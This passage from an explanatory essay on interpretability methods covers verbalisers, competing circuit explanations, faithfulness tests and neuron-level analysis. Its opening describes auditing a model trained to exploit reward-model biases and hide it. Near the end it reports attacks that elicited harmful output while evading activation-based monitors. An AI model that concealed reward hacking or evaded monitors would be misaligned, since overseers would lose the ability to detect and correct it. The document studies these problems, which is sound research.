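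AI agents can use these tools to run their own investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with a verbaliser could find the root cause without seeing any training data, which the team had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The verbaliser didn't always help either, since searching alone worked well when agents had access to the documents that had taught the model about the biases. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the agents' reports using a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until Opus's grades matched theirs on 22 reports.

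### Invented details

Verbalisers often produce false claims. Given activations from a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 verbaliser was accurate on 64% of claims about a text's theme, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.

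Anyone can check claims about a text by reading it. But researchers mainly want to know what a model is computing but not saying, and they usually have no independent record of that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims indirectly. The descriptions mentioned being tested more often when Opus 4.6 was taking a test than in ordinary use. When the researchers made the test more realistic, the descriptions usually mentioned it less often and never more often. This supports using the descriptions to compare groups of answers, but it doesn't confirm any single description.

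A high reconstruction score doesn't confirm one either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Descriptions used at the start | Final reconstruction score | Final accuracy of claims |
|---|---|---|
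| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The reconstructor may work well even when little of a description is true. Even the false descriptions nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and an autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, scored 0.67. Training also lowered the accuracy of the ordinary descriptions, which was 21% at the start. The experiment used a small model and little data, and the Opus 4.6 verbaliser is much more accurate despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. Still, two sets of descriptions can be almost equally useful to a reconstructor even if one is far more misleading to a person.

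Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a secret code in the wording, which would also make the descriptions misleading. Paraphrasing the Claude descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly.

Researchers can also train *activation oracles* to answer specific questions about activations, but these have similar problems. In one test, when asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle gave a made-up, unrelated reason involving memorable brand names. Rewording the questions shifted scores by about 10% in either direction.

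### Understanding or testimony

Making an assistant much more accurate wouldn't settle what readers gain from its reports. Suppose an assistant studies ARC's trained ten-weight network and reports that it almost always points to the smaller number. A reader who believes this has learned a fact by being told, which philosophers call learning by *testimony*, but she can't work out from it how the network will handle two nearly equal numbers.

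Suppose the assistant adds that, when the numbers are close, the network in effect multiplies them by very slightly different amounts and compares the results. She can now work out that nearly equal prices may cause mistakes, even if the report doesn't mention mistakes. By de Regt's standard the account is intelligible to her, because she can see what follows from it.

She still has only the assistant's word that the account is true. If the assistant had wrongly told her that the network stores both numbers and then compares them, she would have found that just as easy to reason with. A summary can give her an explanation she can use, but she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant to have her own grounds for believing it. The researchers who found the faulty training data behind the Russian answers had evidence of this kind.

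Such evidence is much harder to get for the claim that nothing else in the network matters. No single experiment can confirm it, and the reader can't examine every combination of parts herself. She has to rely on the assistant's record with other networks, which doesn't show whether it would find something hidden in a way it has never encountered.

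## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

A researcher has little reason to believe an explanation that passes all her tests if a conflicting explanation would pass them too. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria. Philosophers of science call a lack of identifiability *underdetermination*, because the evidence doesn't determine which theory to accept.

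Interpretability researchers often write about "discovering the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one, but they seldom state this assumption of identifiability.

### Listing every explanation

Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network that computes *exclusive-or* (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise, so there are only four possible input pairs. They searched this network with the two methods researchers usually use.

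The first way is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A search through every subset of the network's components found 85 circuits that gave the right output for all four inputs. An interpretation describes each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations that fitted its activations, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

The second way is to choose an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry out its steps, using interchange interventions as the test. For just two candidate algorithms, a computer search found 159 mappings between steps and neurons with perfect scores.

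One reason for these large numbers is that some combinations of values never occur. A gate with two inputs must specify an output for each of four combinations. Suppose its inputs are "neither number is 1" and "the numbers are not both 1". The first can't be true while the second is false, so one combination never occurs, and two different gates fit the other three. Each neuron with such a choice multiplies the number of possible explanations. Other explanations differ only in wording. "At least one, but not both" is the same rule as "not (both or neither)", so these shouldn't count as rivals.

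Larger networks had more explanations. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, but still more than one. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, yet raised the average number of interpretations from about 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations. In part of a network that classifies handwritten digits, the researchers found 3,209 circuits.

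A language model receives far more than four inputs, and each one could rule out a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not occur in such models, but they want anyone who thinks so to show why.

### One neuron, two meanings

For one of the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. Two of them disagree about a pair of neurons in the first layer, which can be called P and Q. The boundaries in the list imply these activations:

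| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 |
| One 0 and one 1 | between −0.003 and 0.321 | between 0.230 and 0.693 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 |

To describe a neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a dividing line and count activations above it as "true".

The first explanation puts the line for P at −0.003, so P means "not both inputs are 1". It puts the line for Q at 0.693, so Q means "neither input is 1". The second explanation uses the other two lines, which swaps the meanings of P and Q. In both explanations, the network outputs 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. This is XOR, so both explanations are right for all four inputs.

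Suppose a researcher runs the circuit on the inputs 0 and 1, but replaces P's activation with its activation when both inputs are 0. If P means "not both", it is true for both pairs of inputs, so the output should stay at 1. If P means "neither", the replacement changes it from false to true, so the output should change to 0. At most one of these predictions can be correct, and running the circuit normally cannot show which.

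The algorithm-first search of the same network favours the second explanation. In every mapping that passed, the neuron for "both" (or its opposite) was Q, not P. This isn't quite conclusive, because the researchers made those swaps in the whole network and not in the isolated circuit. The swaps also left a new ambiguity, because some mappings with P as the neuron for "neither" scored perfectly, and so did some with a third neuron in that role.

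### When any algorithm fits any network

Early studies that used interchange interventions mapped each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. Later ones usually allow linear mappings, in which a step can correspond to a direction across many neurons. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require mappings to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if mappings can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. The proof covers swaps of activations that the network produces on real inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

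1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce exactly the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a complex enough mapping can recover the network's input from its activations. The mapping can then calculate what the algorithm would output after a swap. By the third assumption, some activations make the network produce that output, and the mapping can supply them. Because the mapping itself performs the algorithm's computation, a perfect score is no evidence of how the network works.

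Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, using the indirect-object task and a simple algorithm that first checks the order of the names. In "A and B went out, and A gave a drink to", the answer is B, but if B is the giver, it is A. With a complex mapping, the algorithm had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. One of the models, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping scored nearly perfectly from the start of training.

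Linear mappings gave more sensible scores, which rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and approached 100% only when training was complete. Sutter and colleagues say the problem in their theorem doesn't arise if researchers allow only linear mappings.

A second safeguard is to test a mapping on new kinds of example. One complex mapping scored low on sentences with names that weren't in its training data. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of how the model handles names in general.

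Neither safeguard is fully satisfactory. There is evidence that networks represent some features non-linearly, so a researcher who allows only linear mappings could miss a mechanism that uses those features. If she allows more complex mappings, she has no principled way to decide when one is too complex. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who use probes had the same problem, since a complex probe can learn a task that the network doesn't perform. They proposed measuring the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, but never agreed on how to balance the two.

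Simple mappings don't guarantee a unique explanation either. The XOR mappings that allowed two possible locations for "neither" assigned each step to a single neuron, which is about as simple as a mapping can be.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also give identical answers by different methods. The networks Nanda and colleagues studied add numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks often average the two numbers' points on the circle instead. They call the first method the *clock* algorithm and the second the *pizza* algorithm, because it uses the inside of the circle, which they picture as cut into slices. Yip and colleagues later examined the pizza algorithm in detail.

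At a single frequency, with k as before, the two algorithms give each possible answer c these scores:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the average point from the centre of the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre and the factor is zero. The same is true of 2 and 8. Because both pairs have the same average, the pizza algorithm can't distinguish them, even though the correct answers are 8 and 10. A pizza network overcomes this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

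Both of the main networks in the study added correctly on a clock with 59 hours, so their answers didn't reveal which algorithm they used. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by other evidence:

- In the pizza network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between a and b. In the clock network it did not.
- When the researchers isolated one circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.
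- With only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between a and b. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

This case involves two networks with one explanation each, although it is sometimes grouped with the XOR results, in which one network has two explanations. It is encouraging because richer evidence settled a question that accuracy couldn't. It also shows the risk of reusing an explanation for a different network. Someone who assumed that the pizza network used the clock algorithm would predict its answers correctly but would not expect noise to affect nearly opposite pairs the most.

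*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as about every fourth number. Combining groups with different spacings leaves only one candidate. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders after division by several others. The two explanations are therefore compatible at a more abstract level. But they differ at the more detailed level, which an engineer needs to predict which sums will fail if she removes a circle.

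### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same group as the XOR study, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and comparing it with a *null*, a network that lacks the mechanism in question. The simplest null has the same architecture but random weights. A researcher applies her method to many such networks and calculates:

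p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + random networks tested)

If a researcher tests 100 random networks and none scores as high as the one she is studying, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small p means the score would be unlikely if the network had no relevant mechanism.

The paper applies this test to probes that predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. This is because a random network still passes on a good deal of information about the words it receives. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited BERT with computing things that were already present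 in its input.

This test is worth running, but it can't show which of two rival explanations is correct. The two explanations of P and Q could both score better than explanations of random networks and still contradict each other.

Circuits found in language models can also vary with the data and settings used to find them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled a dataset, leaving out some examples and repeating others, and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap was 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure is above 0.8.

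Changing the search settings had even larger effects. In a version of Llama with about a billion weights, two searches with different settings looked for the circuit that picks a year later than the one in the prompt. They found circuits of 28 and 10 connections, which shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20, so behavioural faithfulness gave almost no reason to prefer either circuit.

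Méloux and colleagues don't treat this variation as proof that the circuits aren't identifiable. Some of it may come from small samples and from the fast approximations in their search methods. Better methods could reduce that part, whereas non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data.

### Can better evidence leave only one?

One possible remedy is to set stricter criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests this on a tiny network that copies a binary input into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Three circuits reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together.

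Preferring smaller circuits makes the problem worse because it eliminates the circuit with both neurons, the only one that describes the whole network. It also gives no reason to choose between the other two, since A and B play identical roles. Interventions work better. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0. Setting B to 1 eliminates the circuit with A alone in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons passes all the tests.

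Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations with perfect scores, so stricter testing always helps, but it is hard to know which tests to add. The interventions that distinguish A from B are obvious, but in a large model, a backup component may become active only in certain contexts, and a researcher who doesn't know about it won't know what to test.

Another suggestion is to rely on several kinds of evidence. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework inspired by cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers explain a network at several levels and try hard to disprove each explanation. The work on the clock and the pizza is a good small-scale example, since the scores, the isolated circles and the effects of small changes to the inputs all supported the same explanation. Independent tests are more useful than repeated ones because a wrong explanation is unlikely to pass them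 all by luck. But they can't distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions in every test.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that each network contains only one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, the ur-explanation. Their definition of explanatory faithfulness does help with the XOR circuit, because it requires explanations to match the activations themselves. P's activation falls into one of three ranges, depending on whether the input contains zero, one or two 1s. The explanations "not both" and "neither" each merge two of those ranges, so each leaves out a distinction present in P's activation. An explanation that described P as roughly counting the 1s would match better than either.

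Even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that only one ur-explanation exists, researchers may be unable to tell which of their candidates matches it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point without rejecting the idea of a true algorithm. Identifiability matters most to people looking for the true algorithm, because they need evidence that singles it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a person depends partly on the concepts she already has, so two people could reasonably describe the same computation differently.

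### Do rivals matter if they predict equally well?

Méloux and colleagues also consider the more relaxed reply that an explanation only needs to support prediction and manipulation. Physicists can describe the same moving objects with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. The two use different quantities but make identical predictions, so an engineer can use whichever is more convenient. If rival explanations of a network were always like this, nobody would need to choose between them.

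The reply works when the rival explanations agree about everything the user wants to know. The dispute about P and Q doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the XOR circuit's output, because both explanations are right about all four inputs. But they make different predictions about what happens if she changes P, so she can't rely on either to plan that change. Rival explanations can also make different predictions when nobody intervenes, as the two rules for Li and colleagues' bracket networks do on new strings.

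Rival explanations therefore weaken the case for a prediction only if they disagree about it. Suppose a researcher has run the two-neuron copying network on both inputs but hasn't intervened on it. All three circuits predict that the output will equal the input, so she can trust that prediction without knowing which circuit is right. Now suppose she wants to ablate A to stop the network from outputting 1. The A-only circuit predicts that this will work, while the other two predict that B will still produce a 1. If she had found only the A-only circuit, she would have wrongly expected the ablation to work.

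This is a good reason to follow the advice in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and report every explanation that passes the tests, rather than picking one. A researcher can then check whether those explanations give the same prediction for the case she cares about. If they differ, she can test that case next.

Nobody can list all the explanations for a large model. The best available substitute is probably to search for a rival explanation that passes the same tests but makes a different prediction about the case that matters. Failing to find one is some evidence for the original prediction, but how much depends on how widely the researcher searched.

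Agreement among explanations is also weak evidence if they all share a mistaken assumption. A researcher could find hundreds of explanations for a bracket network that all assume it checks nesting. If the network counts brackets instead, all of those explanations would be wrong about the same new strings.

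## Do circuits leave out too much to count as explanations?

Even when researchers propose different circuits for the same behaviour, they usually assume that a small part of the network produces it and that they can ignore the rest when explaining it. A good explanation can leave things out, just as a good explanation of how the heart pumps blood doesn't mention the liver. But an omission is a fault if the missing part would change a prediction, and critics have several reasons to think this happens often.

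### Scores that depend on the test

The same circuit can pass or fail a faithfulness test depending on what researchers put in place of the activations they remove. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list this as one of six choices in designing a test. Researchers also choose how finely to divide the network, at which tokens to intervene, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They can remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one, and they can replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along one connection. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each combined these choices differently.

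Testing a circuit by ablating whole components can hide a missing connection. Suppose component A sends its output to B and C. All three are in the circuit, but the circuit includes only the connection from A to B. If a researcher ablates only the components outside the circuit, C still receives A's output, and the circuit may pass because of a connection it doesn't include. If she instead ablates the connections outside the circuit, she cuts the one from A to C, and the circuit may fail. Wang and colleagues specified which connections belong to their indirect-object circuit, but they tested it by ablating whole heads.

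Miller and colleagues found that the scores of this circuit and others were highly sensitive to such choices. They conclude that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researcher's method. This is a strong reason to distrust a figure like "87% of the model's performance" when it is reported without the method, but not a reason to give up on circuits. When a researcher states her method, her claim is definite, and others can check whether the circuit also scores well under different methods.

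Averaging can also hide differences between a circuit and the model. Suppose the model gives the right name a logit 3.5 higher than the wrong one on every sentence, while the circuit's difference is 6 on half the sentences and 1 on the rest. Both average 3.5, so the circuit is perfectly faithful by Wang and colleagues' measure, although it doesn't match the model on any sentence.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* compares circuits with models one input at a time, using three tests:

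- *Equivalence*: the circuit should do better than the model about as often as it does worse.
- *Independence*: after researchers knock out the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit on purpose.

The study applied them to six circuits. Two were simple programs that researchers had coded into networks by hand, and the other four came from trained transformers.

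| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-coded circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (completing the description of a Python function) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit that does very slightly worse than the model on every input fails the equivalence test, while the circuit that alternates between 6 and 1 passes. Even so, the hand-coded circuits show that a circuit can meet all three standards, but none of the four circuits from trained models did. Those four were still far better than random parts of the model, so the searches had found something real but incomplete.

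Circuits can also be too narrow. In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers identified a group of components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Researchers can fairly say that such a circuit explains only the original format, but then they are no longer claiming to explain how the model handles the task in general.

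Searching for the smallest circuit that scores well may make the result less faithful to the model. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates Gao and colleagues' main results on sparse models, using three tasks in ordinary English, such as matching pronouns. It gives four lines of evidence that their method of isolating circuits produces unfaithful ones, and warns against judging circuits only by size and performance.

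### When other parts take over

Ablation can understate how much a component matters, because other components may compensate for its loss. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues studied this *self-repair* in a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights while it recalled facts. Some layers contributed a lot directly to the model's answer, yet removing them changed the answer only a little. Compensation typically restored about 70% of the original output. These backups formed even though the developers hadn't used *dropout*, a technique that encourages a network to develop backups by switching off random parts of it during training.

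Suppose layer A adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and a later layer B normally adds nothing. When a researcher removes A, B starts adding 7 points, so the score falls by only 3. If she also holds B's output at its normal value, the score falls by 10. The 10-point drop describes how the network normally gets its answer, but an engineer who plans to delete A needs the 3-point figure because it includes B's compensation.

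Self-repair therefore makes ablation harder to interpret, but it doesn't make mechanisms impossible to find. An explanation can include backup components, as Wang and colleagues' circuit does with its backup name movers. Backups are hard to find, though, when they do nothing until another part fails. Self-repair may also explain some failures of the independence test. If the rest of the model can still do the task after researchers knock out a circuit, they may have overlooked parts that always contribute, or other parts may have taken over. In either case, removing the circuit isn't enough to remove the behaviour.

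### What a dictionary of features loses

Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features also leave something out, because the autoencoder reproduces the network's activations only approximately. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short notes, estimates that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into one layer of a language model usually made the model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A circuit that runs through several layers needs several autoencoders, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

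Published scores tended to make this hard to see. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 10.0 if researchers replace one layer's output with zeros, and is 2.4 if they replace that output with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95%. But a model near the end of its training may need an enormous amount of computation to get from 2.4 to 2.0. As Bushnaq points out, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

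In the same thread, Leo Gao basically agreed, and added that comparing autoencoders with zeros gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda also agreed, but noted that converting loss into computation is difficult, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful. The estimate is from 2024, so the exact fractions may not hold for newer autoencoders. However, a different method had the same problem. The weight decomposition that Bushnaq's team published in 2026 also left the model about as good as it had been after a tenth of its training.

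A large error undermines the claim that a feature circuit contains everything relevant, though some of its features may still be right. The missing information might be noise, or it might include a signal that would have changed the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features even from networks with random weights, so finding features that look sensible isn't enough to settle which is the case.

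Researchers can avoid this error by building circuits from neurons, which are already part of the network. They had mostly stopped doing so because they thought it would take too many neurons, each with too many meanings. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of parts as autoencoder features, so the number of neurons is not an obstacle. They used these neurons to trace circuits from input to output.

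### Is finding a good circuit too hard for a computer?

Whatever the parts are, someone has to search for the right combination of them. Consider a network with six switches as its inputs, exactly one of which is on at a time. It has five neurons and outputs 1 if at least one of them is active:

| Neuron | Active when this switch is on |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 or 3 |
| B | 4, 5 or 6 |
| C | 1 or 4 |
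| D | 2 or 5 |
| E | 3 or 6 |

The network outputs 1 whichever switch is on. The smallest circuit that always does the same consists of neurons A and B. But if a researcher tries removing neurons one at a time, starting with A and then B, and restores only those whose removal changes the output, she ends up with C, D and E. She can't remove any of these three without changing the output, so she may not notice that a smaller circuit exists.

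She could try all 32 combinations of five neurons, but 300 neurons would have about 10⁹⁰. Choosing the fewest neurons that cover every switch is an example of the *set cover* problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2024) proved much more general results of this kind in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Even in simple layered networks, it is computationally hard to find the smallest circuit that is enough to produce a behaviour, or the smallest set of parts whose removal changes it. Many of the problems they studied stay hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable, though some less ambitious ones have fast algorithms.

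These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every possible network (unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false), but they don't show that the networks people train are among the hard ones. Finding the best weights for a network is also hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent routinely finds good ones.

The smallest circuit may not be worth finding anyway. An engineer who knew only that circuit would wrongly expect deleting part of it to break the network, as with the network that copies its input into two neurons. The complete list of five neurons is a better explanation, and finding it doesn't require a clever search.

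The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle to certainty. A network with 100 on-off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations, so a researcher can't run them all to check that a circuit always agrees with the network. She needs an argument that covers many inputs at once, as in the work on compact proofs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise tries to give automated circuit searches provable guarantees.

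### The objection from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that better searches would help. They argue in AI Frontiers that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, with a great many parts and many weak, nonlinear connections between them. Such systems have properties that none of their parts has alone. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every air molecule, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up each brain cell's contribution.

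Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large for a short explanation to capture fully. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, whereas people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

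The argument from size works against anyone who hopes to explain a large language model in a paragraph. It doesn't affect researchers who accept long explanations, as those at ARC do, or who want a short explanation of one behaviour at a time. Biologists can't explain the human body in a paragraph either, but nobody concludes from this that the body has no mechanisms.

The comparison with weather is a weaker objection than it looks, because meteorologists can explain a thunderstorm without tracking individual molecules. They describe how warm, moist air rises, cools and releases its water, which is a mechanism with large parts. Complexity may be a reason to look for larger parts in neural networks too, but it doesn't suggest that there are none.

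The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. A circuit that accounts for 99% of a behaviour could miss exactly the inputs that a safety engineer cares about. But the same point applies to the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. A single pattern for honesty is an even shorter description than most circuits. They reply that developers can make models safer by measuring and adjusting such patterns directly, without understanding the mechanisms. This may be true, but being able to control a model in this way doesn't show that anyone understands it.

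Hendrycks and Hiscott base much of their case on the field's record, saying that after more than a decade the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Google DeepMind's interpretability team seemed to share some of this disappointment when it announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A poor record is a good reason to spend less on the methods that produced it, but it is weaker evidence about what a network contains, because researchers may have been looking at the wrong parts.

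### What are the parts?

Researchers must choose the smallest parts of a circuit before they can search for one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that they usually also assume each part performs exactly one operation. Suppose an attention head does one job with names and another with dates. A circuit for names would include the whole head, and a reader might expect deleting the head to leave the model's handling of dates unaffected. These assumptions also make it hard to discover an algorithm that nobody has specified in advance.

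*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) reaches this problem from another direction. The essay began as an attempt to explain circuits in Darwinian terms, as units that training preserves or eliminates. But the predictions depend on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious answers don't seem consistent. CarolusRenniusVitellius once thought that where one circuit ends and another begins was a detail to fill in later, but now regards it as the main problem. One incomplete proposal is to work backwards, by looking for parts of a network that training selects together.

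Appealing to features doesn't automatically settle whether circuits leave out too much. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates the assumption that networks represent features as directions in their activations from the assumption that people can interpret those features. People often conflate the two, but a network might use directions that nobody can interpret, or it might represent familiar concepts in a more complicated format. Both assumptions could also be the wrong way to think about networks.

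Experiments suggest that different activations can produce the same kind of behaviour. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues attacked monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful output. They found inputs that made the model produce such output more than 90% of the time, with activations that the monitors almost never flagged. They then retrained a monitor on the successful attacks and attacked it again. After more than 70 rounds of this, they could still find new activations that the monitor missed.

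The experiment shows that someone who has found one pattern behind a behaviour can't assume that the behaviour is absent whenever the pattern is. Some critics go further and conclude from such results that looking for causal parts is of limited use for safety, because a network can produce the same behaviour in so many ways. That conclusion is too strong, because the attackers searched deliberately for unusual activations, and a model may still use the same few mechanisms on nearly all ordinary inputs.

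### The case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on individual neurons too soon. In 2019, when he was at OpenAI, he and Chris Olah studied neurons in InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic* and attributed their behavior to superposition. If they were right, the mix of meanings in a neuron was more or less arbitrary, and researchers had to separate the features before they could study anything.

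But a neuron can respond to several things without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network represents an object's brightness and size with two neurons. One neuron could hold brightness plus size, and the other brightness minus size. Both neurons respond to both properties, but the network has as many neurons as features, and adding the two activations gives exactly twice the brightness.

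In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1. He instead blames a flawed architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. When Cammarata trained a model of the same size on the same data with newer architectural features, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things. The neuron for cats and cars had apparently been responding to a V shape that both share.

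For language models, the essay's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. The activation of a neuron can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction, or *pole*, separately:

| Share of neuron poles | What they do |
|---|---|
| about 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| about 7% | two related jobs |
| about 2–4% | not yet understood |

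In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Much of the change since then seems to come from better tools. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* appeared to have unrelated functions because the tool used to interpret it covered only the preceding words. Researchers later noticed that the neuron often became active when the next word was "boat".

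Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the patterns it detects were unrelated.

The essay recommends treating the 90% figure as a rough guide. Cammarata says it depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one job. At lower activations, for example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to people and objects associated with him.

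Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others.

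They also had AI agents describe each neuron they tested. With these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom relates to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that such a simulation could undo. The descriptions also let the researchers write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that they had identified what the neurons respond to.

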